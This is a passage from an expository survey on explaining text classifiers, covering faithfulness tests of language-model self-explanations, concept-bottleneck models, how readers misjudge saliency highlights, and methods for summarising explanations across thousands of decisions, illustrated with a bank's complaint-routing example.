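Researchers test written reasons by treating them as predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. The language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. One hypothesis was that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it. When the researchers' software renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. The same test works for a label. If the model writes that it chose "complaint" because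 of the double charge, someone can remove the double charge from the text and run the model again.

Two studies led by Harry Mayne used tests of this kind and reached rather different conclusions. The more favourable is Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 language models short profiles and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, for instance on whether a patient had heart disease, together with an explanation. Other language models then predicted the answer for a similar profile, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is

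gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 76%, they add 6 of the 30 possible percentage points, a gain of 20%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues infer that a model has some knowledge of itself that an outside observer lacks.

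Some of the explanations misled every predictor. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest models and about 7% for the leading models of the time. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. The model chose to let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to make the car swerve into the men.

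Language models made the predictions in this study, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped people predict a model's answers. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had altered the questions. Better predictions are limited evidence that an explanation is accurate, because it can reveal a model's general tendencies without identifying what decided a particular case.

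The less favourable of Mayne's studies, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven language models to write counterfactuals for their own answers. The tasks used only two to four facts about a person or a house, so the researchers could run every combination and find the smallest change that would alter the answer. When they asked simply for a counterfactual, 97% of the edits on an income-prediction task changed the answer, averaged over the models, but many edits were far larger than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, only 36% of the edits on the income task changed the answer. Averaged over all the models and tasks, 15% of the edits made with this instruction were the smallest that would change the answer.

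Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, and 91% of the model's failed edits failed under every wording, so these failures were not just random variation.

Kalyvas and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ordinary text, in which ten language models edited film reviews and short passages to change the labels they had given them. Success rates ranged from 3% to 96%, and each doubling of a model's size added about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship between success and general ability. The tasks may explain the difference, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes most sentiment labels without requiring the model to locate its own threshold. A model that can write a convincing positive review will pass this test even if it can't identify why it labelled the original negative.

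In one version of the experiment, the model first listed the words that had caused its label and then changed only those. This version most often produced the closest edits and the best match with words that people had marked as evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it also makes the explanations less faithful, but their figures are mixed. Its edits changed the label more often than those from the plain prompt in 11 of 20 settings, but less often in all six settings that used Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters. For those models, the extra step mostly made the explanations more plausible and less accurate.

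Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested stated reasons that cite missing information. Llama-3.1-8B had to pick a film from a list of short profiles, and it rejected one film, saying that its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, the model switched to that film. Adding an unrelated sentence about Chilean football did not change its choice.

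The overall results are less clear than this example. In one of three experiments, cases in which only the named fact changed the model's decision were 3.57 times as common as cases in which only the unrelated sentence did. The other two experiments found no statistically significant effect. In one of them, even an unrelated sentence had more influence when Rastogi added it to the rejected profile than to a profile the model had not mentioned. About 32% of the specific complaints were also false because the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact, which a clerk could discover by reading it.

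Examining a model's internal activity cannot yet replace rerunning the model to test an edit. Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model three tools that translate another model's internal activity into words or named concepts, but none helped it predict which edits would change the other model's behaviour.

An untested written reason is a hypothesis about the classifier. Such reasons are often informative, and the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' 2026 study improved predictions for every model, but a reader can't tell from the wording whether a particular reason is misleading. After rerunning the classifier without the double charge, the bank can truthfully say whether removing it changed the label.

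### Models in which the explanation takes part in the decision

A linear classifier needs no such test, because it computes its decision by adding up the word contributions. Researchers have tried to give neural networks the same advantage by making the decision depend on the explanation. In one design, a first network selects a few words and a second assigns the label using only those words. The label then cannot depend directly on any word outside the selection. But if the networks are trained together, the first could select a comma for every complaint and a full stop for everything else. The second would then assign the right labels, but the selections would be useless to a reader.

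A concept bottleneck uses named concepts instead of words. The network first estimates how strongly each concept is present in the text and then computes its output from those estimates. Steerling-8B, the language model trained on masked text, has a layer of this kind. Madsen and colleagues, who developed it, set two conditions for a faithful attribution:

- **Agreement:** the attribution predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change when someone changes the input or an internal variable.
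- **Validity:** the model's training included changes of the kind used in the test.

They argue that post-hoc methods fail at least one of these: gradients and written reasons lack agreement, and SHAP lacks validity because standard training does not include incomplete texts.

Steerling-8B's concept layer contains over 33,000 named concepts, plus others that the model forms during training and that have no names. The score for an output y is a sum:

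score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Each φ_c(y) is the contribution of one concept, and ρ(y) is a residual that no concept accounts for. Suppose a similar model gives "complaint" a score of 3.0, made up of 1.3 from "double charge", 0.7 from "anger", 0.6 from unnamed concepts and 0.4 from the residual. Because this layer only adds the contributions, setting the one from "anger" to zero must lower the score by exactly 0.7, to 2.3.

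How much the concept layer reduces accuracy is harder to determine. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of similar-sized models on benchmarks, but those models used more training computation and a different design, so the comparison does not isolate the layer's effect. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the layer, and report that it causes a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with computation. This comparison is fairer, but it measures how well the models predict text, not how accurately they classify it. The smallest models also complicate the result, because their concept layer was larger than the rest of the network.

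It is also unproven that the concepts mean what their names suggest. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. An explanation would report this concept's exact contribution to the score under a misleading name. For Steerling-8B, a language model rated how well the words associated with each concept matched its name and description, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5.

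Even when the residual is small, people may not be able to understand the rest. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for about 88% of the size of the contributions in Steerling-8B, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. In the invented example, the equivalent figure is 87%, but named concepts supply only 67%.

The guarantee is also weaker for words than for concepts. Steerling-8B scores words using integrated gradients, starting from a mask token. Its training covered both masked and intact words, but not the mixtures of the two along the path between them, so the validity condition is not fully met. The concept layer shows how "anger" affected the output, but not how earlier layers detected anger in the text. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

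A bank with such a classifier could truthfully report how much each concept variable added to the complaint score and how much of the score the concepts leave unexplained. To tell a customer that her anger affected the decision, the bank would also need evidence that the variable named "anger" responds to anger and little else.

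## What one explanation asks of its reader

A faithful explanation can still fail to help its reader. A bank clerk who sees a message with some words shaded has to judge how much each word mattered and whether to accept the label. That may take more effort than she can spare, or she may judge quickly and get it wrong.

### Measuring cognitive load

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task requires. Nobody can measure it directly, so researchers ask people about it, time them or count their mistakes.

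The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. A much shorter alternative, the Single Ease Question, is one rating of how easy or difficult the task was. Both record only the effort that people notice, and both cover the whole task, so high reported effort may be due to a badly written message rather than its explanation. Telling the two apart requires a second group that does the same task without the explanation.

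Reading time is easy to record but hard to interpret. A clerk who spends a minute on a message may be reading carefully or confused, and one who spends two seconds may have understood it at once or given up. In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) paid crowd workers to do 100 small reading tasks each, which took about 18 minutes, or 11 seconds per task. They discarded the work of anyone who finished in under two minutes, but a cut-off like this cannot identify a worker who took the usual time while thinking about something else.

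Error counts require a known right answer, and they don't measure effort. Two clerks may both sort every message correctly, even though one finds it exhausting. A misleading explanation can also increase errors, even if it is easy to read.

### Misread highlights

The simplest question about a highlighted word is how important it looks. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022), 50 crowd workers saw 150 sentences from reviews, with each word shaded according to its score. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores were random, so the ratings should have depended on the shading alone.

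Shading had by far the largest effect on how important readers thought a word was. But among equally shaded words, readers rated longer ones as more important, up to about eight letters, after which the ratings fell. In the bank's message, "transfer" would tend to look more important than an equally shaded "for". Schuff and colleagues suspect this is because longer words have a larger coloured area. Readers also rated words as less important in long sentences, and their ratings rose as the session went on.

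Readers' own opinions also influenced their ratings. They gave higher ratings to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning, as if they were partly rating what would have mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they saw no reason why a full stop should matter. This habit is a problem for developers, who are looking for words that have high scores but shouldn't matter.

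Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people, using scores from integrated gradients instead of random scores. Word length was the only irrelevant feature that had a significant effect in all three studies.

The shading of nearby words also affects how important a word looks to readers. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. When two words formed a common phrase, such as "New York", strong shading on "New" could make "York" look more important. When neighbouring words were unrelated, strong shading on one made the other look less important. With SHAP scores, the effect within phrases came from the word on the right instead of the left, so a designer could not easily correct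 for it. The researchers present their study as proof that such effects exist in one language and one kind of display.

When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with a bar chart, with one bar per word, the effect of word length disappeared, but most of the other distortions remained. They also tried adjusting the colours, with stronger shades for words that people tend to underrate. This removed the drift over the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. The adjusted colours also no longer show the actual scores.

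These distortions are small compared with the effect of the shading itself, and neither study tested whether they lead to worse decisions. *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments* (Rahimi and Jain, 2022) examines the more basic question of whether readers notice when highlights are meaningless. Rahimi and Jain gave 56 people ten reviews of products and restaurants, each with a label from a sentiment classifier and five highlighted words. The highlighted words were the five with the highest gradient scores in half of the reviews, and random words from outside the top five in the rest. Participants were asked whether the highlighted words strongly suggested the label.

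On average, people accepted 4.0 of the five real explanations and 2.6 of the five random ones, so they could tell the two apart only to some extent. Rahimi and Jain suspect that readers invent a connection once they know the label. It is therefore believable that the clerk found "branch", "Tuesday" and "transfer" a sensible basis for a complaint.

The survey has weaknesses, however. The highlights were random, but Rahimi and Jain describe no random assignment of people to groups. Participants could also read the whole review, and the researchers assumed the labels were correct, so some people may have been agreeing with the label rather than the highlights. A random word can also happen to be informative.

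### Predicting the classifier's output

An explanation that helps someone understand a classifier should make that person better at predicting the classifier's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this for five kinds of explanation, including LIME and anchors, on text and tabular data. Participants predicted the model's output for new inputs (forward simulation) and for changed versions of inputs they had already seen (counterfactual simulation).

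Clear benefits were rare. LIME helped people predict a classifier's outputs on tabular data, and explanations based on prototypes (typical examples) helped in counterfactual simulation. There was no clear evidence that LIME or anchors helped with text. Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate the explanations, but the ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped. So a bank that asked its clerks which display they preferred would learn little about which one they understand.

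In tests of this kind, the explanation can easily reveal the answer. If red means "complaint" and blue means "general queue", a reader can name the label from the colours without learning anything about the classifier. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) note in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* that Hase and Bansal left explanations out of the test phase for this reason. Their own study gave participants more opportunity to learn by letting them edit a text and see how the prediction and the explanation changed. Participants also had to edit texts to lower the classifier's confidence.

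In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) cite Arora and colleagues' study as one where local explanations did not help, and point out that it did not identify the cause. They make a similar complaint about other negative results, including Hase and Bansal's. Researchers had suggested that the explanations were poor, or that people forgot the examples or were confused, but had not tested these suggestions.

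### How readers reason from scores

Bin Rawshan and colleagues studied how people use scores by asking 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output. The inputs were tables with five attributes, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine, rather than texts. Some students saw signed scores, which show how strongly each attribute counts for or against a label. Others saw unsigned scores, which show how much each attribute supported the model's prediction but not what the prediction was. The bold words in the bank's message are closer to unsigned scores.

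Everyone who saw signed scores added them up, at least roughly. For the bank's message, a reader would add 0.31, 0.24, 0.12 and −0.05 to get 0.62, and predict "complaint". Unsigned scores led to three different strategies:

- Some students worked out from earlier cases which label each attribute favoured, and then added up the scores.
- Some looked at the attributes with the highest scores and tried to remember a case with similar values.
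- Some looked for patterns in the scores alone and ignored the values, which is a mistake because the same score can support either label.

A few students became confused and ignored the explanation. Like the students who had no scores, they decided that one or two attributes usually matter and watched only those.

CoAX is a mathematical model of these strategies. In most of them, the reader compares the new case x with each remembered case x′, which has a weight of

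S(x, x′) = exp(−α d(x, x′) − λ ln Δt)

where d is the distance between the two cases, α is how sensitive the reader is to that distance, Δt is the time since the reader saw x′, and λ is the rate of forgetting. Bin Rawshan and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so a case from four minutes ago counts half as much as an equally similar one from a minute ago. Cases that have faded below a threshold drop out. The probability that the reader predicts a label is the total weight of the remembered cases with that label, divided by the total weight of all remembered cases. The strategies differ in which attributes enter into d. The adding strategy uses the sum of the scores instead.

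Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online, after ten practice cases with feedback. People who could see scores generally predicted the model's decisions better than people who had never seen any, and signed scores helped slightly more than unsigned ones. People who had practised with scores also did better after the scores were removed. This result is more convincing, because people can add up visible scores without understanding the model. The size and reliability of these differences varied between the three datasets.

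The researchers used CoAX to infer each person's strategy from their answers. With signed scores, everyone with an identifiable strategy added the scores. With unsigned scores, 37% to 39% added them, and 22% to 35% seemed to ignore the explanation. For about 14% of all participants, none of the strategies explained their answers better than random guessing did.

CoAX gave more accurate probabilities for people's answers than three standard machine-learning models. But on a second measure, which penalises extra parameters, two of the three did better than CoAX for readers with signed scores. The inferred strategies are therefore plausible reconstructions, and some readers may have been doing something the 20 students never mentioned.

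These findings apply only partly to text. A table has the same attributes in the same places every time, so a reader can learn that high alcohol usually favours one label. The bank's messages each have 30 or more words instead of five attributes, and the words differ from message to message. Showing each word's sign should still help, because a clerk who sees "transfer" in bold cannot tell whether it counted for or against "complaint".

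### Do explanations overwhelm their readers?

The experiments so far mostly measured errors. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, also asked about effort. They had 288 people approve or reject loan applications, each shown as a table of eleven attributes. One group had no help, and another saw a model's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four more groups saw all of this plus one form of explanation: SHAP scores as bars, an anchor rule, three similar applications, or three counterfactual versions of the application. After each of eight applications, participants answered the Single Ease Question on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult).

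Cau and Spano do not report that any form of explanation made the task feel harder. The model's confidence had the clearest influence on load, with an average rating of about 3.3 when the model was confident and 3.7 when it was not. Counterfactuals were associated with lower load when the recommendation was correct, but this result comes from an analysis the researchers added after their planned tests.

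The form of an explanation seems to matter more than the amount of information on the screen. The similar applications had almost the same layout as the counterfactuals, with three extra rows and the differences highlighted, but had no measurable effect on load. Participants rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the SHAP bars, even though the counterfactuals were associated with lower load.

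Low load did not mean that people were doing well, as the averages for the eight applications show:

| Model's recommendation | Correct decisions | Difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, high confidence | 88% | 3.2 |
| Correct, low confidence | 57% | 3.8 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 28% | 3.5 |
| Wrong, high confidence | 21% | 3.4 |

People found loan applications easier to judge when a confident model misled them than when a model with low confidence was right. Agreeing with a confident recommendation takes little effort, whether or not it is correct. The same could happen with a text classifier that displays a probability of 0.99, although a clerk can judge a short message for herself more easily than a layperson can judge a table of income and loan figures.

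Longer explanations need not be more useful. Lu and colleagues showed crowd workers only the highest-scoring words of a film review, with dots in place of the rest, and asked whether the review was positive or negative. The table gives the share of 100 reviews for which the most common answer among five workers was correct:

| How the words were chosen | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words | 40 words |
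|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 74% | 81% | 87% | 87% |
| LIME, default settings | 30% | 28% | 47% | 44% |
| At random | 25% | 42% | 41% | 54% |

With integrated gradients, most of the benefit came from the first five words, and there was no gain after 20. With LIME, even 40 words were no better than a random selection. The workers guessed the review's true label, not the classifier's output, so the test measures how informative the words are to a person, not whether they are faithful to the classifier. The result suggests that a designer can leave out most of the shading on a long text without making the explanation less informative.

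The evidence that more information does harm comes from tabular data. In CoAX, Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied how many features people saw and found that explanations can make it harder to notice a model's mistakes. They also report that several large experiments found explanations ineffective. CoAX's own simulations, which used one to nine attributes, suggest that signed scores have the opposite effect. As attributes were added, simulated readers without scores became worse at predicting the model, while those with signed scores became better.

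That result arises partly because CoAX's simulated readers can add up any number of signed scores without extra effort, while the real students often looked only at the longest bars. Bin Rawshan and colleagues present the simulations as hypotheses for experiments with people, and suggest using CoAX to choose how many features to display. Lim had worked on the same problem as a co-author of *COGAM*, a 2020 paper on measuring and moderating the cognitive load of explanations.

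There is much less evidence about expertise. Most participants in the loan study had little or no experience of approving loans. Cau and Spano found no significant difference in load or accuracy between people who enjoy demanding mental work and people who do not, but enjoying such work does not make someone an expert in the task. Some people struggle with even the basics of a display. Bin Rawshan and colleagues kept 335 participants and turned away another 165 who failed a simple test of whether they understood the display.

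Practice changes how people read explanations. In the German version of Schuff and colleagues' experiment, the ratings rose for about the first 75 sentences and then levelled off. A clerk would pass that point within days and might then read the shading consistently, though not necessarily correctly. A customer who receives one explanation of one decision gets neither that practice nor the ten cases with feedback that taught Bin Rawshan and colleagues' participants what the scores meant.

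## Explanations for thousands of decisions

A person who checks a bank's classifier has far more explanations than she could read. Jalali and colleagues thought that reading them all was impractical and that a random sample was unreliable, so they looked for an approach between the two. They tested their ideas on a classifier that sorts Yelp reviews into complaints and non-complaints.

They counted reviews with one or two stars as complaints and those with four or five as non-complaints, and dropped the three-star reviews. They then took 15,000 restaurant reviews, 10,000 hotel reviews and 10,000 reviews of beauty businesses, with equal numbers of complaints and non-complaints. The classifier was a small neural network that processes single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to score each word.

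Their results table covers 7,000 test reviews, although they say they held out a quarter of the data, which would be 8,750. The classifier labelled 195 non-complaints as complaints and missed 177 complaints, so 372 labels were wrong and about 95% were right. At a guessed one minute per explanation, a person would need 117 hours, or about three working weeks, for all 7,000 reviews and about 6 hours for the 372 errors. At 11 seconds, the pace of the crowd workers in Lu and colleagues' study, the totals would be 21 hours and a little over one hour.

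Jalali and colleagues recommend reading the texts that a classifier gets wrong. Some of the misclassified reviews would have confused a person too. In others, the network reacted to praise or blame for something else, such as the "better burgers" at a rival restaurant. It also often ignored negation. One customer "did not feel like things were dirty", but the network gave that review a 0.90 probability of being a complaint.

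But there can also be too many errors to read. At the same error rate, a classifier that handles a million messages a day would make about 53,000 errors, and their explanations would take 886 hours to read at a minute each. The bank would also need to know which labels were wrong, and it knows this for test data but not for today's messages. And a checker who reads only errors can miss bad reasons behind correct labels, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting", which LIME exposed.

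Random sampling avoids that last problem but can miss rare faults. If 7 of the 7,000 reviews share a fault, a random sample of 300, which takes five hours to read, has only a 26% chance of including at least one of them.

### From an impression to a rule

People who read a few explanations usually draw conclusions about the whole classifier. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) shows that these conclusions can be badly wrong. In its example, a classifier closely related to BERT correctly labelled a sentence from a film review as positive. SHAP gave "memorable" the highest score, 0.48, and "for" a score of −0.02. A reader might conclude that the classifier gives high scores to very positive words and ignores function words like "for".

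ExSum turns such an impression into a rule with two parts, a description of the words it applies to and a range in which their scores should fall. Three numbers describe the quality of the rule:

coverage = P(the rule applies to a random word)

validity = P(the word's score is in the range, given that the rule applies)

sharpness = 1 − P(a random word's score is in the range)

Coverage here is a share of the words in the data, while an anchor's coverage is a share of texts. Sharpness is needed because a rule that allowed every possible score would always be valid.

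Zhou and colleagues tested the impression about positive words on all words at least as positive as "memorable", which make up 1.6% of the words in the data:

| Predicted score | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 1 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 28.6% |

The obvious generalisation from "memorable" was almost always wrong. To be right nine times in ten, it had to allow almost any score that wasn't negative. The impression about function words was right more often, but still only 64% of the time with a range of −0.05 to 0.05.

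Reading more explanations helps readers predict later scores, but their predictions also become vaguer. Zhou and colleagues simulated a reader who looks at randomly chosen explanations and expects future scores to fall within the middle 90% of those seen so far. For positive words, this rule was valid 45% of the time after one explanation, 75% after ten and 82% after 30. Sharpness fell from 56% to 26% over the same range, which accounts for part of the gain in validity. A simulated reader who began with beliefs about how the classifier ought to work reached a validity of only 66% after 30 explanations.

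The researchers then wrote nine rules by hand, using 300 sentences and software that adjusts the ranges. Together the rules covered every word, and they were valid for 89.4% of the words in new sentences, but a random score would fall within the predicted range about 74% of the time. Writing the rules took about three hours and relied on a sentiment score for each word. The film-review data included these scores, but a bank would have to produce them for its own messages.

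ExSum tests statements about SHAP scores, but the scores may still misrepresent the classifier. One of the two invented complaint classifiers requires both "charged" and "twice", while the other requires either word. The words have the same Shapley values in both classifiers, so a rule about those values would be equally valid for both.

Anchors also generalise poorly, even though they look like rules. An anchor's high precision holds only for altered copies of the text it explains. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, computed anchors for 50 film reviews and tested them on other reviews. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the average anchor applied to 7% of reviews and was correct about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

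### Picking representative cases

If a checker can read only 30 explanations, software can choose 30 that differ from each other. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called submodular pick, in the paper that introduced LIME. It has four steps:

1. Compute a LIME explanation for every text.
2. Give each word an overall importance, which is higher if the word has large scores in many texts.
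3. Pick the text whose explanation contains the greatest total importance.
4. Pick the text that adds the most importance from words not yet included, and repeat until the reader's limit is reached.

Suppose that the overall importance of "charged" is 5, of "twice" 4, of "nobody" 3 and of "rude" 2, and that the bank has three messages:

| Message | Words in its explanation | Total importance | Added after picking A |
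|---|---|---|---|
| A | charged, twice | 9 | – |
| B | charged, nobody | 8 | 3 |
| C | nobody, rude | 5 | 5 |

The software picks A first. B has the second-highest total, but it repeats "charged", so C comes next. This shortcut does not always find the best selection, but mathematicians have proved that its total is at least 63% of the best selection's total.

Zhou and colleagues compared submodular pick with random selection. With 30 sentences, the words in the picked explanations made up 57% of the words in new sentences, against 51% for random ones. But when they used each word's scores in the explanations to predict its scores elsewhere, the predictions held 73% of the time for the picked sentences and 78% for the random ones, which they explain by submodular pick's under-representation of common words. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults, but it gives a better picture of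 what the classifier usually does, so it deserves more credit than Jalali and colleagues give it.

Submodular pick also reduces only the number of explanations a person has to read. The software still has to explain every text before it can choose which explanations to show. At LIME's default of 5,000 copies per text, explaining 7,000 reviews takes 35 million runs of the classifier.

### Adding up scores

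One can also combine all the explanations into a list of words instead of choosing among them. Jalali and colleagues did this with the scores from their Yelp classifier, leaving out very rare words. The words that counted most towards a complaint were "misleading", "tasteless" and "miserable". Reassuringly, nearly all of the top 20 were plainly negative. A checker can read such a list in a minute.

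However, the list covers few of the decisions. A text classifier may use tens of thousands of words, so even the top words contribute little to its overall performance and appear in only a very small share of messages. Jalali and colleagues estimate that a checker might need at least the top 100 words to cover a good share of the messages. Words further down the list are also harder to judge, since it isn't obvious whether "minutes" or "st" is a reasonable sign of a complaint.

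Adding up scores also removes the context. If "great" scores 0.4 in half of the texts and −0.4 in the other half, perhaps because it often follows "not", its scores cancel out and it disappears from the list. A list of single words doesn't show how the classifier handles negation either. The top 20 words looked sensible, and only the individual errors showed that the network was ignoring words like "not".

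### Grouping messages and words

To get more detail, Jalali and colleagues add up the scores separately for messages grouped by topic, by length and by the share of words missing from the classifier's vocabulary. Grouping by missing words can expose unfairness. If a complaint classifier finds few complaints among messages with many unknown words, it may be missing complaints from customers who don't write in English. Their example is an invented review in Spanish that calls a place "decepcionante" (disappointing), a word not in the classifier's vocabulary.

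Grouping also shows where to look for errors. Among restaurant reviews of 50 to 79 words, the classifier wrongly reported a complaint in 1.76% of cases, compared with 4.48% among longer reviews. A checker with limited time could start with the longer reviews. These rates come from only 87 errors across four length groups, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Words can also be grouped, for example by part of speech. About half of the top words were adjectives. To look for gender bias, Jalali and colleagues compared each word's embedding with those of words such as "he" and "she". They found little cause for concern in the classifier trained on all topics, but when they trained a separate classifier for each topic, one classifier's top words included "tina", "natalie" and "jennifer". A classifier that relies on women's names could be biased, although these names were rare. The method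 also wrongly flagged "recipes" and "thoughtful" as potentially gendered.

Jalali and colleagues also appear to have swapped the labels for hotels and beauty in their tables. One of their "hotel" errors is a review of a nail salon, and one of their "beauty" errors is about a cheap hotel near Disney's theme parks. The swap is easy to overlook in the lists of top words, which contain only hints, such as "talented" and "gentle" for hotels, but it is plain from a single review. The swap also suggests a harmless source for the women's names, which may belong to salon staff whom customers praised.

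### Extracting rules for the whole classifier

A list of words cannot show which combinations matter, so some researchers instead use a list of if-then rules that imitates the classifier. These rules are usually tested for fidelity, which is how closely their labels match the classifier's. In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) used rules to imitate a neural network that sorts newsgroup posts into electronics, medicine, space and cryptography. They scored each word by gradient times input, kept only the sign of the score, selected the 1,000 most useful words, and used a rule-learning program to find combinations that reproduce the network's labels.

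Some of the rules are simple. One is that if "circuit" counts in favour of the predicted label, the post is about electronics. It was correct for all 32 posts it covered. Another requires "used" and the absence of eight other words, including "key" and "medication", which helps to rule out cryptography and medicine. Highlights could not show these absences. This rule was correct for 36 of 43 posts.

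The rules reached a fidelity of 0.80, measured as an F1 score. When they assigned a post to a subject, the network nearly always did too, but they missed about 31% of the posts that the network assigned to each subject. The F1 score is inflated because Sushil and colleagues kept the best of many runs and tested the rules on the same posts they had used to find them. Other sets of rules, which did almost as well, gave the same label as the chosen set to at least 94% of posts but shared only 50% to 79% of its rules. The published rules are therefore one of several nearly equivalent descriptions of the network.

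The same team improved the method in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2020). They found the rules on training texts, scored them on new texts, and replaced single words with short phrases that can contain gaps. They applied the method to LSTMs that classify film reviews or predict from hospital notes whether a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. On the film reviews, they also tried a set of anchors chosen by submodular pick.

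| Classifier | Source of the rules | Number of rules | Fidelity (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, from discharge notes | Scored phrases | 16 | 97.9% |
| Sepsis, from other notes | Scored phrases | 196 | 77.3% |
| Film reviews | Scored phrases | 87 | 80.2% |
| Film reviews | Anchors | 10 | 70.3% |

The discharge notes gave the best result because about 70% of the notes for patients with sepsis mention it by name, and the first rules look for such mentions. Without those notes, the network had to rely on less obvious evidence, and even 196 rules imitated it less well. So rules are short and accurate when a classifier uses a simple cue, but people checking a classifier need more help when it is complicated. The ten anchors were easy to read but rather absurd. They classified a film review as negative if it contained "the" and as positive if it contained "a" or "no".

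The high fidelity may also be partly due to the rules' use of scores for how strongly each phrase counted towards the label the network had predicted. These scores could contain information about that label that isn't in the words alone. A checker would also need the network's scores to apply the rules, so she can't do it just by reading a message.

Simple models can also be trained to imitate a classifier. Cesarini and colleagues trained a decision tree with 20 rules to copy a classifier of film reviews, and the two agreed on 76% of reviews when both used 10,000 words. A logistic regression agreed with the classifier on 99%. But the logistic regression and the classifier both add up word weights, so this result gives little reason to expect that a logistic regression would imitate a neural network as closely.

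Another approach looks for a few features that together settle most decisions. Koriche and Bounia define the relevance of a set of features K for a whole classifier as

relevance(K) = P(f(x) = f(z))

where x is a random input and z is another random input with the same values for the features in K. A relevance of 1 would mean that these features always determine the label. They prove that a near-optimal small set can be computed in manageable time, even though the same task for one decision is intractable for many classifiers. Their proof assumes that the features are independent of each other, which words are not. A handful of words would also do little for the bank, because most messages contain none of them and would therefore count as alike.

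### Which explanations people prefer

Cesarini and colleagues compared explanations of one review with explanations of the whole classifier in a study with 42 people recruited online, most under 40. Participants decided whether film reviews were positive or negative, sometimes with an explanation and sometimes without. They then rated four explanations of one review on a scale of 1 to 5, and for another review chose the explanation they trusted most.

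| Explanation | What it describes | Average satisfaction | Chosen as most trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list from logistic regression | Whole classifier | 3.04 | 27 people |
| Decision-tree rules | Whole classifier | 2.96 | 9 people |
| Anchors | One review and others with the same words | 2.62 | 1 person |
| LIME | One review | 2.55 | 2 people |

People preferred the global explanations, but the local ones seemed to save more time. Anchors shortened response times the most, and LIME did somewhat better than the global word list. Cesarini and colleagues conclude that local explanations are more useful and global ones more satisfying.

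The evidence on usefulness is weak, because the study reports how quickly people answered but not how often they were right. A hint that points to a label can speed people up by giving them something to copy. The evidence on people's preferences is clearer, but those preferences may reflect plausibility more than accuracy. One reason people gave for trusting an explanation was that its words were "really related to the movie". Words that matter across thousands of film reviews will usually seem related to the movie, whether or not they affected the classifier's decision on a particular review.

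### The auditor and the customer

An auditor, who checks a classifier on behalf of the bank or a regulator, has thousands of explanations to review and wants to know how common a fault is. A summary is suitable for this even if it is wrong about some messages. If the bank's classifier missed 4% of complaints in long messages and 1% in short ones, the auditor could demand a fix without knowing why it missed any particular complaint.

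A customer whose long complaint went to the general queue would learn little from those percentages, because length may have had nothing to do with her case. A list of the classifier's top words may include none of hers, and a rule that imitates the classifier may give her message a different label than the classifier did. Sushil and colleagues state that their 2018 method cannot produce rules for a single text. She needs an explanation of the decision on her own message, even if it takes effort to read.

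However, she has only one explanation to read, so the number of explanations doesn't burden her. The clerk in the complaints team reads messages all day, but the bank could reduce her load by sending her only the doubtful ones.

Nobody at the bank can check a million explanations before they go out. Software can check each counterfactual by running the classifier once, but there is no equally simple test for highlights, so the bank would have to rely on an auditor's evidence that its highlighting method usually works.

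## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

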